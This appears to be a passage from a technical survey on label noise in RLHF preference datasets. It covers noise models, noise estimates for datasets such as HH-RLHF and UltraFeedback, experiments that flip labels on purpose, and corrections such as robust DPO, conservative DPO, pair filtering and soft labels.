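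Avoiding the most extreme scores when choosing preference pairs may help. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that, with 200 responses per prompt, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the average score usually trained better models than pairing the highest and lowest. If scores follow a normal curve, the upper response would be around the fifth highest of the 200. The better results would be expected if many of the most extreme scores were wrong, but they could have other causes.

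The quality of the reward model also affects how far developers can trust large margins. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compares selecting training prompts by the size of the reward gap with selecting them by the variance of predicted preferences. In its experiments, selection by reward gap fell furthest behind selection by variance when the scores came from the smallest and least reliable of three reward models.

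## Noise rates in real datasets and their effect on training

The damage wrong labels do in training depends on how many there are and which pairs they fall on. Researchers usually model label noise in one of two ways. Under uniform noise, every label has the same probability ε of flipping after the labeler has decided. Under instance-dependent noise, that probability varies from pair to pair and is usually higher for close or ambiguous pairs.

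Uniform noise weakens preferences without reversing them. If a labeler would choose response A with probability p, the recorded label favours A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

When a random fraction ε of preference labels is flipped, the better response's expected share of the labels moves toward one half, and its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% flips, a response whose reward is higher by 1 gets 59% of the labels instead of 73%, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to many such labels would estimate the gap at 0.37. The ranking stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, but learning it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

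Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study uniform noise alongside a simple instance-dependent model:

P(A preferred) = σ(gap / ω).

When ω is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A larger ω represents labelers with more random error.

Most of the errors in earlier sections are instance-dependent:

| Source of error | Labels it reverses |
|---|---|
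| A wrong click or a mix-up in the data | Any label, at the same rate |
| An annotator's random error, or sampling in an LLM judge | Mostly close pairs, in either direction |
| Position bias, with the order shuffled | Mostly close pairs, in either direction |
| A preference for length or formatting | Pairs whose better response is shorter or plainer |
| A reward model's misjudgment of some feature | Pairs that differ in that feature |

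Preferences for length or formatting produce biased label flips, which always favour the same kind of response. A model can learn this pattern along with the real preferences, but it can't learn one from wrong clicks because they are random.

### Estimates for five datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise rates with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags those that look wrong.

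| Dataset | Labeler | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and an LLM | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | LLM | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last two figures are probably too high. The reward models in this study learn from individually labeled responses instead of pairs. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of single responses, which the team divided into high and low. HH-RLHF and SHP (a collection of Reddit replies) record comparisons, and the appendix doesn't explain how the team turned those into labels on single responses. But 321,600 is about twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF, which suggests that the team split each pair and marked the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad.

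Splitting pairs this way would create apparent errors even if every comparison were correct. When both responses to a prompt are poor, the better one is still labeled "good". If response quality followed the same normal distribution for every prompt, even the best possible classifier given each response's exact quality, but not the response it was compared with, would contradict 25% of the labels. If average quality also varied between prompts as much as quality varies within them, the figure would be 33%.

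These percentages don't predict Cleanlab's output, because it doesn't flag every contradiction, but they show that splitting could account for much of the 39%. A classifier that had learned nothing would contradict half of a balanced set of labels, so the 48% for SHP may mean only that a Reddit reply, read alone, rarely contains enough information to tell whether it was preferred over another.

The low figures, by contrast, understate the noise. Dividing ratings into high and low hides most mistakes on close pairs, because a response that deserved a 9 and one that deserved an 8 both count as high even if the labeler scored them in the wrong order. Shared bias is also hard to detect this way. If GPT-4, which rated the responses in UltraFeedback, consistently overrated long ones, the classifier would learn to predict high ratings for long responses and wouldn't flag those ratings as errors.

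Pan and colleagues take the low estimates as evidence that HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF are clean enough to use as ground truth in their experiments. Their training method also ignores a share of the data equal to the estimated noise rate, so a developer who applied it to HH-RLHF would discard 39% of the samples, many of which may be correct.

### Labeling the same pairs again

Checks that keep the pairs intact give lower figures for HH-RLHF. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies that each group was wrong about 25% of the time, if both were equally accurate and made independent errors. That sample may have been unusually hard, however. The ten reward models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF also disagreed with about 25% of its labels on average. Im and Li cite earlier estimates of 25% to 30%.

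None of these percentages separates mistakes from pairs in which neither response is clearly better. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each, and sorted the pairs by the size of the margin from a reward model trained on the full dataset.

Among the 20% of pairs with the largest margins, GPT-4 matched the original label 83% of the time and was unanimous on more than half of the pairs. Among the 20% with the smallest margins, it matched the original label less than half the time, which is no better than guessing, and was unanimous on fewer than 40% of pairs. Many of the apparent errors in HH-RLHF therefore probably come from pairs on which neither label is clearly right. But GPT-4 isn't a neutral judge, and a bias it shares with the reward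 model would raise agreement on the pairs with large margins.

### When one labeler trains the next

Independent errors in human labels partly cancel out when a reward model is trained on those labels and then used to label new pairs. Suppose annotators pick the better response only 70% of the time on a certain kind of pair. A reward model trained on 100 such pairs will almost certainly learn the right preference, and can then label new pairs of that kind correctly.

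Biases that annotators share don't cancel out, and the reward model can make them stronger. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the reward model learns a bonus of 0.41 for length. Without other errors, it then scores the longer response higher in every such pair, so the share of labels favoring the longer response rises from 60% in the human labels to 100% in the reward model's labels. If the shorter response is better by 0.3, annotators with the same bias would still choose the longer one 53% of the time, and the reward model would choose it every time.

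The reward model adds errors of its own. If it matches the annotators' usual choice on 85% of new pairs, and that choice is correct on 90% of them, the new labels are correct on

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%

of pairs, provided that the two kinds of error are independent. The second term counts the pairs on which the reward model departs from the annotators' choice and happens to correct a mistake. If the reward model reproduces all of the annotators' mistakes because they come from a bias it has learned, that term disappears. The new labels are then correct on only 75% of pairs.

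Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested a chain of this kind in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the annotators. The large model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and measured how much higher the large model scored the chosen responses.

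Aouad and colleagues found that with M training pairs, the best improvement grew roughly as √(log M), so each doubling of the data helped a little less than the one before. They then redrew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The same curve still fitted well, though R² (1 for a perfect fit) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest model. They suggest that it takes more data for the noise to average out.

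A good fit shows that the curve kept its shape, but not how much the noise lowered the reward. The changed labels were also mostly on close pairs and had no consistent direction, and errors of this kind are the most likely to cancel out. The experiment can't show the effect of biases that the large and small models share, because the small models were judged against the large one. If the large model rates long answers higher, small models that do the same are counted as successful.

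### Planting random flips

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels more directly by flipping some on purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four datasets and four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped at random, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy. They lost the least on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena preferences, and the most on HH-RLHF.

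Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant, but reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the loss look small. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing, which is right on half of pairs, would reach 71% of the peak, and a model at 79% of the peak would be right on only 55% of pairs.

The flips also moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%, as the formula for uniform noise implies. This made the models better calibrated. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the reward models had been overconfident.

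Label noise can reduce the quality of a language model's responses more than it reduces a reward model's accuracy. A 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points could lower a language model's win rate by 30. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.1% with the original labels and 25.1% with 20% of them flipped at random.

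Im and Li explain mathematically why some data tolerate randomly flipped labels better than others. In their setting, a language model reads a statement and learns which of two fixed answers to prefer. If its internal representations clearly separate the two kinds of statement and there are enough examples, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%. If the separation is poor, the error rate starts to rise at a much lower flip rate.

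In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with label flip rates from 0% to 50%, accuracy held up longer on statements about willingness to make acausal trades than on statements about wanting to remove safety precautions. The model separated the first set better, meaning that it more easily distinguished the two kinds of prompt in that set. An instruction-tuned version separated both sets better and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated fewer. Two responses can differ clearly in wording and still be equally good, so these results don't directly show how the quality gap between responses affects tolerance to label noise.

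### Flips that depend on the pair

Biased flips do more damage than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to flip based on features of the pair, such as response length. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, with DPO on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF whose chosen and rejected responses are much easier to tell apart. Accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 98.9% with no flips to 93.5% with 10% of labels flipped, 83.5% with 20%, 73.3% with 30% and 58.6% with 40%.

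Accuracy fell by about one percentage point for every percentage point of labels flipped, as it would if the model had learned the flipping rule and applied it to the test pairs. Random flips can't have this effect because they follow no rule the model could learn.

Cho and colleagues compared random label flips with flips that made the data seem to favour shorter responses, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and HH-RLHF. Dr. DPO, a method designed to resist label noise, did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based flips reached 20%. Protection against random errors may therefore fail, or even make results worse, when the errors consistently favour the same kind of response.

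Label flips may do less harm when they are concentrated on close calls, but the most direct test of this is hard to interpret. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, used labels marking which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, and flipped these labels more often when the two strengths were similar. Raising a noise setting from 1 to 16 didn't reduce accuracy or win rates, and some results improved slightly.

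If the strengths were UltraFeedback score differences, which can't exceed 9 points, even the clearest label would have kept its direction only 64% of the time at a setting of 16, and nearly all the labels would have been close to random. Yet win rates fell when the same team flipped 50% of the labels uniformly, which also makes them random. The two results are hard to reconcile. These labels also compare strengths instead of responses, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary preference labels.

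### Correcting for a flip rate of 0.2

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects the training loss for a flip rate that the developer supplies. Write L(recorded) for the ordinary DPO loss on the label in the dataset, and L(opposite) for the loss if that label were reversed. Then

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded) − ε × L(opposite)] / (1 − 2ε).

With a flip rate of 0.2, the robust loss is 1.33 × L(recorded) − 0.33 × L(opposite). If 20% of labels really do flip at random, the subtracted term cancels their effect, so the average robust loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels.

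Conservative DPO uses the loss 0.8 × L(recorded) + 0.2 × L(opposite). This amounts to training on a soft label that gives the chosen response an 80% probability of being better, instead of 100%.

A single flip rate doesn't suit close pairs, because most of their reversed labels come from the labeler's uncertainty, which the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for. A developer who finds 20% of labels reversed and sets ε to 0.2 counts that uncertainty twice. The table shows the gap each loss would produce given many labels on similar pairs, if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and none flip by accident.

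| True gap | Labels for the better response | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.00 | 2.04 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.00 | No limit | 1.22 |

An average noise rate of 20% might combine a 45% reversal rate on close pairs with 5% on clear ones, and so describe neither group. Assuming a 20% noise rate for every pair, robust DPO exaggerates the small reward gap on the close pairs by about two-thirds. On the clear pairs, its correction gives a preference of (0.95 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 125%. No finite gap can produce that, so training keeps widening the gap. Conservative DPO makes every gap too small.

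Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from its length, its current margin and how well the model predicts its text. Training alternates between the language model and the flip estimates, using each to update the other. This greatly reduces the influence of labels that the model rates as unlikely to be correct. If the model gives a recorded label a 5% chance of being correct and the estimated flip rate is 0.2, the label's weight in training is 0.95 under ordinary DPO, 1.28 under robust DPO and 0.12 under the new method.

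The table shows Pythia-1B's accuracy on clean test pairs after training with feature-based flips.

| Loss | UltraFeedback, 20% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, 20% flipped | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.6% | 51.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 59.0% | 53.9% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 61.7% | 47.7% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| Separate rate for each pair | 69.8% | 70.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

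Robust DPO helped when 20% of labels were flipped but was worse than ordinary DPO at 40%. Estimating a separate flip rate for each pair worked far better, but the test suited that method unusually well, because the researchers flipped the label of every pair whose features exceeded a threshold under the same type of formula that the method learns. Once a model has learned such a rule, the flipped labels are as informative as clean ones. This may be why accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of labels flipped than the 67.2% reached with 10% flipped.

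Before deliberately flipping labels in UltraFeedback, the team also removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, about 31% of the training data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the close pairs that real labelers reverse most often.

The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the flip rates are already accurate, but real labels alone may not determine them. For example, a 60–40 split can come from a reward gap of 0.41 with no flips, or from a unanimous preference with 40% of the labels flipped.

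### Dropping close pairs

Developers who don't trust the labels on close pairs can drop the pairs, keep them with soft labels or record them as ties. Lin and colleagues argue for dropping the pairs. They train a first reward model on all the data, remove pairs with small margins, and train again on the rest.

They argue on theoretical grounds that training treats every recorded preference as certain, which distorts the loss when the better response would win only slightly more than half the time. If p is the better response's chance of winning, the squared error in the loss for one pair is (1 − p)² × gap². They average the two factors separately and multiply the averages, which makes pairs with a small p look harmful.

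Both factors depend on the gap, however, so averaging them separately is misleading. The squared error, calculated pair by pair, is 0.008 for a gap of 0.2, 0.07 for a gap of 1 and 0.02 for a gap of 3. Near ties are the least harmful pairs by this measure, because the model gives the two responses almost the same score and a wrong label barely changes the loss.

The experiments support filtering better than the theory does. Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved the final language models for three open base models, as judged by GPT-4. It also raised the reward models' "calibrated accuracy", but this is the accuracy implied by a model's own margins. Training on clear pairs could raise it by making the model more confident, even if its rankings didn't improve.

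Filtering by the absolute size of the margin also keeps pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. In the ensemble study of HH-RLHF, GPT-4 disagreed with the labels on those pairs most often.

Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the model. Shen and colleagues compared training on pairs of dissimilar responses with training on a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. However, similar wording is only a rough sign of similar quality. Cho and colleagues also point out that a pair with a small margin may be either an informative hard example or mislabeled.

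One method reduces the weight of unstable pairs instead of dropping close ones. During training, it nudges the language model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most. In tests with deliberately flipped labels, the flipped pairs tended to get the lowest weights. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the method's length-controlled win rate was 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO.

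### Keeping them as soft labels or ties

Chittepu and colleagues trained one model on a sample that represented weak preferences (close pairs) and strong ones equally, and another on a sample in which strong preferences appeared more often. The first model was more accurate on test pairs, at 80% compared with 71%, but its responses beat those of ordinary DPO less often, 57.8% of the time compared with 62.4%.

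This doesn't prove that the labels on close pairs taught the first model anything useful about quality. The test labels came from the same kind of LLM scores as the training labels, so a model could gain accuracy by learning the judge's habits. The first model's accuracy also rose slightly when the researchers randomized the labels that compared preference strengths. They attribute its high accuracy mainly to how they sampled the pairs.

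A soft label would keep a close pair in the training data without treating its winner as certain. If 55% of annotators prefer one response, the label would be 0.55 instead of 1. Measuring that percentage for each pair is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 97 judgments for an evenly split pair. Rougher labels could still be useful because a reward model learns from many similar pairs. An LLM judge's verdict probabilities could provide such labels, and they cost much less than human votes.

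Results from conservative DPO, which gives every pair the same soft label, offer indirect evidence for soft labels. With 20% feature-based flips on HH_Golden, Xu and colleagues found that models trained with conservative DPO beat the starting model 62.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for ordinary DPO, although the two methods had almost the same accuracy on test pairs. On UltraFeedback, the win rates were 66.1% and 56.4%. Because the soft label is the same for every pair, these results support using soft labels to protect against wrong labels, but not to represent close pairs.

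A related option is to record how strong each preference is. Chittepu and colleagues compared two losses that use this information. One requires a wider margin when two responses' scores are further apart, and the other gives such pairs more weight. After one pass through the data, the margin loss beat ordinary DPO 61.3% of the time and the weighted loss 53.7%. After two passes, the figures were 56.1% and 59.5%, so neither loss was consistently better than the other.

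The evidence is most direct for recording ties. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that close pairs did harm when recorded as ordinary wins but not when recorded as ties. Their experiments didn't include soft labels, though.

A small reward model margin isn't enough to justify labeling a pair a tie, because annotators may hold strong and opposite preferences. In that case, a tie or a soft label of 0.5 would teach the model that the responses are equally good, and dropping the pair would remove the evidence that people disagree.
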